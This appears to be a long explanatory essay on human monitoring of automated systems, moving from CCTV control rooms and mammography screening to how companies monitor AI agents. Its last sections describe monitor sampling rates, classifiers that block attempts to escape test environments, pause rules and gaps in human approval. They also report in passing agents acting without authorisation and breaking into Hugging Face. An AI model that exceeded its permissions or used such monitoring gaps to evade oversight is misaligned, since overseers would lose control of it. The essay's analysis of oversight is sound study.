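A calculation for the control room shows what selective watching can gain and lose. In 1989 Sherman and colleagues found that 3% of the addresses in Minneapolis accounted for half of the calls to which the police responded. Suppose that incidents are equally concentrated among the 200 cameras, so that six of them show five of the day's ten incidents. Suppose also that every incident stays visible for 20 seconds and that a guard recognises any incident he or she looks at:

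| How one guard divides the time | Incidents seen per day |
|---|---|
| One second for each of the 200 cameras in turn | 1.0 |
| Only the six busiest cameras | 5.0 |
| A look at each of the six every 20 seconds, and the remaining time on the other 194 | 5.4 |

Concentrating on the right cameras matters far more than any plausible difference in alertness. The third row is slightly better than the second because checking six cameras takes only six seconds in every 20. The guard can spend the other 14 seconds on the remaining cameras, looking at each about once every four and a half minutes, which catches an additional incident roughly every three days.

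The higher detection total does not show where incidents are missed. A guard who looks at the 200 cameras in turn misses incidents everywhere about equally, whereas a guard who watches only six misses every incident at the other 194. A burglar who knows the guard's habits would choose one of those 194. The choice of cameras can also seem right because guards find incidents where they look, which gives them a reason to look there again, and nobody learns how many they missed elsewhere. Occasionally checking randomly chosen cameras would help reveal those misses, just as auditing the clips that screening software hides helps reveal what the software missed.

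Two operators and 90 minutes of recordings are very little evidence, as Stainer and colleagues acknowledge. The tracker recorded where the eyes pointed, so it would have missed an operator noticing movement on the wall without looking at it. The study also did not measure detection, so it does not show whether these operators caught more crime by using the single screen they preferred.

Better displays have had mixed results. Many guidelines recommend arranging the pictures to match the layout of the site, but Schreibers and colleagues found no statistical evidence that this helps. They also describe an experiment that gave operators an additional monitor for detecting new incidents while they dealt with an earlier one. The operators found it comfortable, but their performance did not improve. This would make sense if they already had enough screens but too little time to look at them.

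### Supervising machines that need help

Watching a feed takes only a look, but someone who supervises a robot, a drone or an AI agent also has to deal with its problems. Researchers in robotics, including Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen, developed a simple formula in the early 2000s for how many such machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out:

fan-out = time unattended / time needed + 1

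Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person takes to get it going again. Suppose each delivery robot can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of help. During those 12 minutes, the person can help four other robots in turn, so one person can supervise 12/3 + 1 = 5 robots.

Senders's limit is a special case of fan-out. A feed that needs a one-second look every 20 seconds goes unattended for 19 seconds between looks, so the fan-out is 19/1 + 1 = 20 feeds, the same number as before.

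The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots take turns. Real machines get stuck at irregular times, and two of them may need help at once. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard model for this situation, which engineers originally used for mechanics who look after several machines. If both times vary randomly around the same averages of 12 and three minutes, each of the five robots has to wait an average of 3.7 minutes before its three minutes of help begin:

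| | Robots take turns | Robots need help at random times |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for help | 0 | 3.7 minutes |
| Robots at work, out of five | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Share of the person's time spent helping | 100% | 80% |

The supervisor seems to have a fifth of the day free, but that time comes when no robot needs help, and it cannot be saved for the moments when three need help at once and some have to wait. The free time therefore does not by itself show that the supervisor could handle a sixth robot. Whether the waiting matters depends on the machine. A parked delivery robot loses a few minutes, but a drone circling with a low battery may crash.

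Mary Cummings and colleagues later extended the formula by adding waiting time to the time needed. Waiting time includes the delay before the supervisor notices that a machine is in trouble. If this delay averages one minute, the fan-out in the example falls from five to 12/(3 + 1) + 1 = 4.

The fan-out formula works best for machines that stop and ask for help. An AI agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working and produce a log that looks normal, so the supervisor has to find the mistake by reading. How long such an agent can safely be left alone depends on how much damage it can do before the next check, which is much harder to measure than how long a robot runs before it gets stuck. A company could easily measure how long its agents run without asking a question, call that the neglect time and calculate a fan-out of 50, but this would only show that one person can answer the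 questions of 50 agents, not that the person would notice their mistakes.

The time needed also tends to grow with the number of machines, although the formula treats it as fixed. A supervisor who returns to one of five robots may remember what it was doing, but a supervisor with 20 probably has to rebuild situation awareness before starting to help. A fan-out calculated from a trial with four machines is therefore likely to be too high when applied to 20.

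### Feeds and hours together

These experiments can't show whether vigilance itself declines faster when there are more feeds. They compare different numbers of feeds, while the experiments on long watches compare different times with the same display. An experiment would have to vary both the number of feeds and the time on watch to answer the question. The trial by Segall and colleagues comes closest of the studies described here, because its watchers had five different loads and worked for four hours, but its main result compares loads, not hours.

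The answer would affect how a company plans its shifts. If more feeds only lower detection from the first minute, the company can set the number of feeds and the length of a watch separately. If more feeds also make detection decline faster during the watch, a guard with 16 feeds needs to be relieved sooner than one with four.

More feeds might make a guard's sensitivity decline more, because they bring more events, and the 1995 meta-analysis of vigilance experiments found that sensitivity declines more in some tasks when events come quickly. But guards largely set their own pace, and one with four feeds may look at a new picture just as often as one with 16. More feeds could even slow the decline by giving a bored guard more to do.

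Comparing percentages can also mislead, because the same loss of sensitivity lowers detection by more percentage points when detection is closer to 50%. Suppose that detection falls from 83% to 73% during a watch with four feeds and from 64% to 51% with 16. The drop is three points larger with 16 feeds, but if false alarms stay the same, d′ falls by about 0.34 in both cases, since z(0.83) − z(0.73) and z(0.64) − z(0.51) are almost equal. Detection with 16 feeds would have to fall well below 51% to indicate that the extra feeds had made the decline worse.

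Such a test would need many incidents. Suppose the true detection rate with 16 feeds fell to 41%, ten points lower than the same loss of d′ would explain. By a rough calculation, an experimenter would need about 950 staged incidents in each of the four conditions (few or many feeds, early or late in the watch) for an 80% chance of finding the difference. The total, about 3,800, is slightly more than the control room has in a year. The experimenter would also have to spread the incidents over many sessions, because people detect more when events are common. Measuring response times, as in the telemetry trial, would need fewer incidents, because a delay in seconds carries more information than a hit or a miss.

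## Whether automated alarms make up for human lapses

A detector can process all 200 feeds at once, and it does not get worse during a night shift. The usual remedy for missed incidents is therefore to have software screen everything and a person check its alarms, as in the screening design. That design was based on an assumed false alarm rate of 1% on ordinary clips. Many detectors do worse, so suppose this one finds 90% of incidents and raises a false alarm on 2% of ordinary clips.

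### How many alarms are real

Of the day's 10,000 clips, ten show an incident and 9,990 do not. The detector raises nine correct alarms and about 200 false ones, or 209 in total. Its alarm precision is 9/209, or 4.3%, so only about one alarm in 23 points to a real incident. In general, with a base rate *b*, a hit rate *h* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

alarm precision = *b* × *h* / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

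When incidents are rare, most alarms are false even if the detector has a hit rate (*h*) of 90% and a false-alarm rate (*f*) of 2%. If 1 clip in 1,000 shows an incident, the odds before any alarm are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies those odds by *h*/*f*, which is 0.90/0.02 = 45, raising them to 45 to 999, or about 1 to 22. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% with no loss of hits.

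Now suppose that a person checks the alarms and confirms 80% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. Guards then respond to 7.2 of the ten incidents and make about ten pointless trips. The table compares this with other ways of using the same detector and the same person, assuming that they make their mistakes independently:

| Arrangement | Incidents found | False reports | Clips a person has to judge |
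|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 8.0 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Detector alone | 9.0 | 200 | 0 |
| Person checks the detector's alarms | 7.2 | 10 | 209 |
| Person judges every clip, and a report from either one counts | 9.8 | 689 | 10,000 |

Checking removes 95% of the false alarms, but it can only lower the hit rate, so the company finds fewer incidents than it would with the detector alone or, on these figures, the person alone. In return, the company makes ten pointless trips instead of hundreds, and checking takes 35 minutes a day instead of almost 28 hours.

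The row for the person alone overstates how many incidents a person would find, because only one clip in 1,000 in that row shows a real incident, and people miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Still, an alarm can raise the number of incidents found only if the person can also report clips that raised no alarm, or if the alarm makes the person better at recognising incidents.

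### Tuning the detector and the person together

The company can lower the detector's threshold so that it raises alarms more readily. This does not change its sensitivity, which is a d′ of 3.34 here. If the values follow normal curves and the person still confirms 80% of real alarms and 5% of false ones, the results are:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Alarms a day | Alarm precision | Incidents found | Pointless trips |
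|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 16 | 37% | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 58 | 13% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 84% | 108 | 7.8% | 6.7 | 5 |
| 2% | 90% | 209 | 4.3% | 7.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 95% | 509 | 1.9% | 7.6 | 25 |
| 10% | 98% | 1,009 | 1.0% | 7.8 | 50 |

High precision is easy to get. At the strictest setting, more than a third of the alarms are real, but the company misses over half of its incidents. Buyers therefore learn very little from a supplier's precision figure unless the supplier also gives the hit rate.

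In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) used signal detection theory to analyse systems in which an automated subsystem judges the state of a process and a human "alerted monitor" responds to its alerts, as in automated factories, flight decks and power stations. They treated the detector and the person as two stages of one system, so the best threshold for the detector depends on what the person does with the alarms. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, credit Pollack and Madans (1964) with the first study of how such pairs perform.

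In the control room, suppose again that a missed incident costs £5,000 and a pointless trip £50. If the detector sent the guards itself, its best false-alarm rate would be about 1%. If a person checked the alarms first and stopped 95% of the pointless trips, false alarms would cost much less, and the best rate would rise to about 6%. Tuning the detector as if it worked alone and then adding a person would cost the company about £3,500 a day, not counting wages for an extra hour and a half of checking.

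But the person may pay less attention to each alarm when there are 500 a day instead of 200, since each one interrupts other work. Raising the false-alarm rate from 2% to 5% gains the company about £1,400 a day if the person still confirms 80% of real alarms, but nothing if that share falls to 77%. So whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on how the person responds, which the designer has to measure with the new threshold in place.

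### When both make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the person and the detector make errors independently, which is unlikely. Rain hides an intruder from both, and both may mistake a large fox for a crouching man.

If either the person or the detector can report an incident and their mistakes are independent, the person misses a fifth of the incidents that the detector misses, and the pair misses 2% of all incidents. If the person instead misses half of the incidents that the detector misses, because they are the dark and blurred ones, the pair misses 5%. Overlapping mistakes are also a problem when a person checks alarms. Clips that trigger false alarms show things that look like intruders, so the person might accept 20% of them instead of 5%, and guards would make 40 pointless trips instead of 10. Overlap does help with real incidents that trigger an alarm. These tend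 to be the clear ones, so the person may confirm more than 80% of them.

For two equally sensitive observers, signal detection theory gives the best result that any way of combining their impressions could achieve. If *r* is the correlation between their impressions,

d′ of the pair = d′ of one × √(2 / (1 + *r*))

Two observers who each have a d′ of 2.0 could reach 2.83 together if they are independent, but only 2.31 if their correlation is 0.5. With perfect correlation, the second observer adds nothing.

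Real pairs usually do worse than this limit. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* notes that people tend to disregard an imperfect aid's advice even when it would help them. The study compared people who had an aid with models that ranged from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient. In related experiments that Bartlett and McCarley published in 2017, the aid was right 93% of the time. People did better with it than without it, but gained far less than an efficient combination would have given them.

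### Checking too little

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people catch automation's mistakes. Volunteers in a simple flight simulator had to keep a marker on target, manage fuel and watch engine gauges. Software normally dealt with engine faults but missed some, which the volunteers were supposed to notice. The software's reliability was constant for one group and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for the other. The group with constant reliability noticed only 33% of the faults the software missed, while the group with changing reliability noticed 82%.

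When the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they detected the faults very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the software was. So competing work caused the missed faults in this experiment as much as trust in the software did. This is a problem for using alarms as a remedy, because companies buy them largely so that staff can do other work.

In a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman, the software failed only once in a 30-minute session, which is closer to real life. People with several tasks often missed the failure, and more of them missed it when it happened near the end of the session than near the beginning.

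Neville Moray objected that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Someone who rarely checks a reliable system may be dividing their attention sensibly and miss a fault through bad luck. To show complacency, an experimenter has to know how often the person should have checked. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey came closer to setting that standard in 2008 with a version of the simulated life-support task. They recorded which readings participants looked up before accepting a diagnosis and compared these with the readings needed to verify it. The participants checked too little, but those whose training had included failures of the aid checked more than those who had only been told it might fail.

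That result qualifies the findings of a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The training may have helped by giving people experience of actual failures, which ordinary practice with a reliable system rarely provides.

### Following wrong advice, or silence

Automation bias leads to omission errors when people trust the machine's silence, and to commission errors when they follow its wrong advice.

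Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both in 1999 with 80 students, also in a simulated flight. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce an event on six occasions and gave wrong advice on six others, although the gauges showed correct information each time. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. The aided students also followed the wrong advice 65% of the time.

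Radiologists are open to the same error. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 of them to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Great | 82% | 46% |

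Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group answered incorrectly more than half the time. The test had no comparison group that judged each image without a suggestion, so part of the drop could come from differences between the images. Also, nobody's health was at stake in the test.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that teams show it too. This is a problem for the AI Act's clause on remaining aware of the bias, but the claim that training cannot prevent it is a strong one, given that the training in most experiments lasted an hour or less.

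### Ignoring alarms that are often false

The opposite mistake is to ignore alarms. In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, depending on the group. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real. If control-room staff did this when only 4.3% of alarms were real, they would check about nine of the day's 209 alarms and find one incident every three days. This is an extrapolation, because no group in the experiment had alarms that unreliable, but operators in many workplaces do.

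Professionals may respond better to alarms when they have other information. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined almost 500 conflict alerts from five American air traffic control centres. Nearly half of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower or less likely to respond. They could see the traffic on their own displays, so perhaps they could judge the situation without relying on the alert.

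Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which means responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work when it does not. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms reduced both, although one might expect them to reduce only compliance and missed events to reduce only reliance. They also found that an aid prone to false alarms did more harm overall than one prone to misses. Their participants may have remembered a false alarm more easily than an event they never heard about.

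### The 70% rule

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids. They plotted how much the aid helped or hurt performance, compared with working unaided, against its reliability and fitted a straight line. The line crossed zero at a reliability of about 0.70, which suggests that people would do better without an aid less reliable than that. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, presumably because they then relied on the aid even if it was poor.

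The 70% figure is the point where a regression line crosses zero. Some aids below it helped and some above it did harm, so it is not the minimum standard that designers sometimes take it for. A larger problem is that "reliability" can mislead when events are rare. If it means the share of all judgments that are correct, the control room's detector scores 98%, far above 70%, although 22 of every 23 alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%. The share of correct judgments is therefore almost meaningless for a control room, though it was a fair summary of the aid in most of the experiments, where events were much more common than one in 1,000.

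### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening provides the best field evidence on this question. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every examination. In AI-supported screening, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10, then one radiologist read those with scores up to 9 and two read those with a score of 10.

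The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software had also marked suspicious places, but the radiologists had instructions to display the marks only at the end of their own reading. They were to recall women in the top 1% of scores for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the results of the screening itself, and later follow-up added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round:

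| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. Here the alarms did seem to make up for human lapses.

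Interval cancers are the harder test because they include the cancers that screening missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", and the count was lower. But Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The result narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that AI support leads to at most 20% more interval cancers.

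Sensitivity in this trial, meaning the share of cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% (262 of 355) to 80.5% (338 of 420). The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next round, the fall in interval cancers should have been much larger. So most of the extra cancers were probably ones that the next screening would have found, ones that would never have caused harm, or the result of chance differences between the groups. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, and 53 of the 76 were invasive, which is some evidence against the explanation that the extra cancers were harmless. The next screening round should show whether finding them early reduced the number of advanced cancers.

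### How the radiologists used the scores

The trial's designers tried to make use of bias. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write in the trial's earlier safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, that a radiologist who knows cancer is common among high scores should be more willing to report it there and less willing among low scores. This design uses the low-prevalence effect, and it is close to what Sorkin and Woods would recommend because the radiologist's criterion adapts to the detector's output.

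Lång and colleagues infer from the unchanged false-positive rate that the scores caused no harmful automation bias. The unchanged rate is good evidence about commission errors. Radiologists were also willing to overrule the software, since they recalled only 39% of the women whose examinations had the highest 1% of scores. But the false-positive rate does not measure omission errors, where a radiologist passes a cancer because the score was low. The later count of interval cancers is evidence about those errors, and it shows no sign that they increased. Lång and colleagues also warn that over-reliance could grow as people come to regard the software as safe.

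Some evidence for that worry comes from another field. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish endoscopists who had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the endoscopists found at least one growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes could explain part of the fall.

MASAI also differs from the screening design in that at least one radiologist read every examination, whatever its score. In the safety analysis, only six of the 244 cancers found were among the 30,464 examinations with scores from 1 to 7. Leaving those examinations unread would have saved about two-thirds of the remaining readings but missed those six cancers, or 2.5% of the total. That may be an acceptable trade-off, but the trial did not test such a system.

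Other studies also found more cancers with AI, but with less certainty. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference small enough to count as non-inferior. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, single radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The review pools these two studies with MASAI for an average increase of 13%, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more, but says this average should not be used because the trials asked different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* also reports higher detection with AI in routine programmes. The rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens in Denmark, and in a German study of 463,094 women it was 6.7 per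 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised.

### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches a company's computers for intrusions. Its alarms are notoriously imprecise. Analysts in the 2022 study *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, explained that many false positives were correct reports of harmless events, such as an administrator running an unusual script. The precision of these alarms therefore depends on whether an alarm counts as correct whenever the reported event happened or only when the event was an attack.

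Companies have begun to let AI investigate these alarms before an analyst sees them, or in place of an analyst. In a 2025 study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 148 analysts investigated two staged alerts. Those with an AI tool were 45% to 61% faster and 22% to 29% more accurate than those without. Dropzone AI, which sells the tool, sponsored the study. Microsoft's researchers reported in late 2024 that companies resolved incidents about 30% faster three months after adopting its security assistant. They compared adopters with non-adopters, who may have differed in other ways.

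These results cover speed and the handling of known alerts. They do not show how many attacks the AI wrongly dismissed, the equivalent of interval cancers in screening. Misses could be counted in MASAI because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms and ends up in a cancer registry. A missed intrusion may never come to light, and if it does, the victim often hears about it from someone else. In *M-Trends 2025*, the security company Mandiant reported that 57% of the victims it had dealt with in the previous year first learned of the intrusion this way.

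A company can audit a sample of the dismissed alerts, but the sample has to be large. If the AI dismisses 10,000 alerts a month and an analyst finds no attacks in a random 300 of them, the true share of attacks could still be as high as 1%, or 100 missed attacks a month (the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/300).

### Graded alarms

One remedy is to have each alarm show how strong the evidence is, which doesn't require a better detector. Of the 209 alarms in the control room, 16 would have passed the strictest threshold, and six of those are real. Only three of the other 193 are real. Staff could respond to the 16 immediately and look through the rest when they have time.

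The AI scores in MASAI's safety analysis work as a graded alarm of this kind:

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10, outside the top 1% | 2,385 | 72 | 30 |
| Top 1% | 490 | 136 | 278 |

A single threshold between 9 and 10 would have treated the last two groups alike, although cancer was nine times as common in the second of them. The trial cannot show how much the grading contributed to its good results, because the AI group had the scores, the marks and the changed reading rules together.

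Experiments that isolate the effect of grading alarms by likelihood have had mixed results. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms on people who were also doing a tracking task. They found that such alarms can help people divide their attention, and that the extra information does not necessarily add to their load. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots did no better with three levels of alert than with two. Grading seems worth having where it is easy to add, as it is in most software. The main danger is that staff stop looking at the weak alarms, which in the control room account for a third of the incidents the detector finds.

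### Inserted test signals

Airports project images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags and tell screeners immediately afterwards whether they noticed them. This makes weapons seem more common and gives screeners feedback, whereas guards normally see few threats and get no feedback.

The idea has decent laboratory support. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues gave people who were searching for rare targets short bursts in which targets were common and feedback was complete. Afterwards, their criterion for reporting a target stayed better for a while, even though targets were rare again and the feedback had stopped. Because the change was mostly in the criterion, they found more targets but also raised more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile where a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm.

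In the control room, adding 20 staged incidents a day to the alarms would raise the share that look real from 4% to 13%. Over 30 days, the company would collect 600 tests, enough to estimate to within about three percentage points what share of real alarms staff confirm. It cannot find this out any other way, and it could use the estimate to set the detector's threshold. Tests placed before the detector, among the raw clips, would also measure the detector's misses.

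Staged incidents have to look like real ones, however. If the same three actors climb the same fence every week, the staff will learn to recognise them. The company also has to end the test as soon as someone reports it, before a guard sets out.

### Handing the task back

Adaptive automation changes the level of automation during the work. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe it as a proposed way to keep the benefits of automation while limiting drawbacks such as over-reliance and the loss of manual ability.

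Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested one version in 1996 with the same three flight tasks as in the complacency experiment. Everybody monitored the automated engine gauges for three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group had to do the engine task by hand for ten minutes. A second group did so only if they had been detecting too few failures, and a control group kept the automation throughout. All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, the first two groups detected significantly more than before.

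A short return to manual work can reduce complacency for at least the rest of a session. But the experiment ended 40 minutes later, and its automation failed often enough for people to get better at noticing failures, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last through a night shift with one failure.

One guard in a control room also could not quite keep up with the manual work, because about seven new clips arrive each minute and a person who needs ten seconds for each can judge only six. In ten minutes of manual work, the staff would see about 69 clips, with a 7% chance that at least one showed an incident, so they would mostly practise on harmless clips, such as those of foxes. To reproduce what the participants in the experiment did, the company would have to insert staged incidents during those ten minutes.

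## How the work is divided when an AI system is being monitored

An AI agent sends commands, which developers call tool calls, to other software, for example to read a file, run a program or upload data. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, which developers call the chain of thought. A company that monitors agents has to find the few harmful actions in logs of tool calls and reasoning, much as the control room has to find ten incidents among 10,000 clips.

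An AI agent is itself automated, unlike a fence being monitored at night. The agent and its user divide the task, while the monitoring software and its reviewers divide the monitoring. These two divisions can be at very different levels of automation. For example, an agent that has to ask before every command works at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten, but monitoring it is manual because the user has to recognise a dangerous command unaided.

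### From the log to the pause

OpenAI and Anthropic both rebuilt parts of their monitoring in 2026, after agents had done things nobody authorised. The steps they describe match the four stages fairly closely.

At the **information acquisition** stage, software logs what the agent does and selects what a monitor will read. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the sampling rates for its own staff's use of the model. One monitor read only the agents' output, including their reasoning. It covered all output from the most common agent programs and 5% of other output that showed signs of tool use. A second monitor also read the prompts. It covered 25% of the exchanges in which a common agent program took an action, much smaller shares of other traffic, and everything the first monitor had flagged.

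A 25% sample is much more likely to catch misbehaviour that spans many exchanges than misbehaviour confined to one. If ten exchanges in a run are suspicious, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. A single harmful command has only a 25% chance of being sampled, unless the output monitor flags it.

**Information analysis.** A second AI model reads the selected material and flags what looks wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step of a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore stopped relying on checks of single actions, and its new monitor reads the whole run as it develops.

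**Decision selection and action implementation.** When that monitor finds signs that the agent is crossing a boundary, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for safety evaluations. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden ones. If the classifier detects an attempt to leave the test environment, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Both systems act first and then inform a person, which is level 7.

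For its research workloads, OpenAI leaves more of the decision to people. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

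| Monitor | Who decides to stop the agent | Level of decision selection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long sessions | Software pauses, and the user may resume | 7 for the pause, manual for the release |
| Anthropic, evaluations | Software blocks the command and ends the task | 7 |
| OpenAI, research workloads | Staff, after an alert | At most 4 |
| The same, if nobody answers (planned) | Software, after a short wait | 6 |

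The last row could also be classed as level 7, the level Parasuraman and colleagues assign to the combat aircraft that takes control from a pilot who does not respond.

Automating the pause and leaving the release to a person follows their advice, since a wrong release could do much more harm than the delay from a wrong pause. But in a long session the user releases the agent, and the user wants the work finished. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is better in this respect, because uncertainty leads to a pause. Suppose a pause costs £2,000 in idle computers and prevents a loss of £1 million if the flag is real. Pausing then pays whenever the probability of a real flag exceeds 0.2%, so a responder who waits to be convinced that the flag is real will pause far too late.

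With the two half-hours combined, up to an hour can pass between the flag and the pause. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, so an hour would have been fast enough in that case. But OpenAI is making this claim in hindsight, about monitors it improved after learning what to look for.

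### Three ways to divide the monitoring

Developers combine these steps into three main arrangements:

| Stage | A person approves each command | A classifier approves, a person sees exceptions | Everything runs, people audit a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Low: the command appears on the screen | High: software selects the commands to check | High: software logs and samples |
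| Information analysis | None | High: the classifier judges the danger | High: monitors score, filter and summarise |
| Decision selection | None: the person allows or refuses | High: the classifier allows or blocks (about level 9) | Low: staff decide whether to investigate |
| Action implementation | High: one key press stops the command | High: the block takes effect at once | Low: staff undo the damage if they can |

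### A person approves each command

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless. To test whether users notice the dangerous commands, an experimenter has to know which ones they are.

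Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what was being measured. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The company's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The published totals are enough to reconstruct how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

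| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers were least useful where the classifier failed, because their mistakes overlapped with its own. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

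Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their sensitivity (d′) is unknown. If they refused 3%, the share of all prompts that real users refuse, their d′ was z(0.136) − z(0.03), or about 0.8. Telling such people to be more suspicious would not solve the problem, because they could match the classifier's 89% only by refusing about two-thirds of all harmless commands, which is too many for anyone to work that way.

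Performance also got worse within a session. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but the drop may partly reflect differences between testers, because those who click quickly get through more prompts. Without the refusal rate for harmless commands, we also can't tell whether testers became worse at distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones (lower sensitivity) or less willing to refuse commands in general (a stricter criterion).

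The company has an interest in these results because it sells the product that did better. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, and developers might read more carefully when their own database is in danger. The behaviour of real users gives little reason to expect this. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to approve nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

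So users often ran the agent at a different level from the one the designer chose. A company could truthfully say that its agent asks for permission, and that a person can refuse, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires, even though its programmers had moved the agent from level 5 to level 7 or higher on their own. In Parasuraman and colleagues' procedure, the designer sets the level, and there is no step for users who change it because the job is tedious.

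Users did push back when Claude Code asked them to approve a plan, rejecting 39% of the plans it presented. Some of these rejections surely reflected preference rather than concern about danger, but they show that users read plans. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes the work in the same terms the user had in mind when choosing the task. This partly supports Hancock's view that designers should change the job before they blame the person monitoring.

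### A classifier approves and a person sees exceptions

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its subscriptions. Anthropic explains how it reaches a decision:

1. Commands that only read or search, and edits inside the project's own folder, go ahead without a check.
2. A fast filter judges every other command with a single yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
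3. If the filter objects, the same model judges the command again, this time reasoning about it first.
4. If it still objects, the agent gets a refusal with the reason and has to look for a safer way.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

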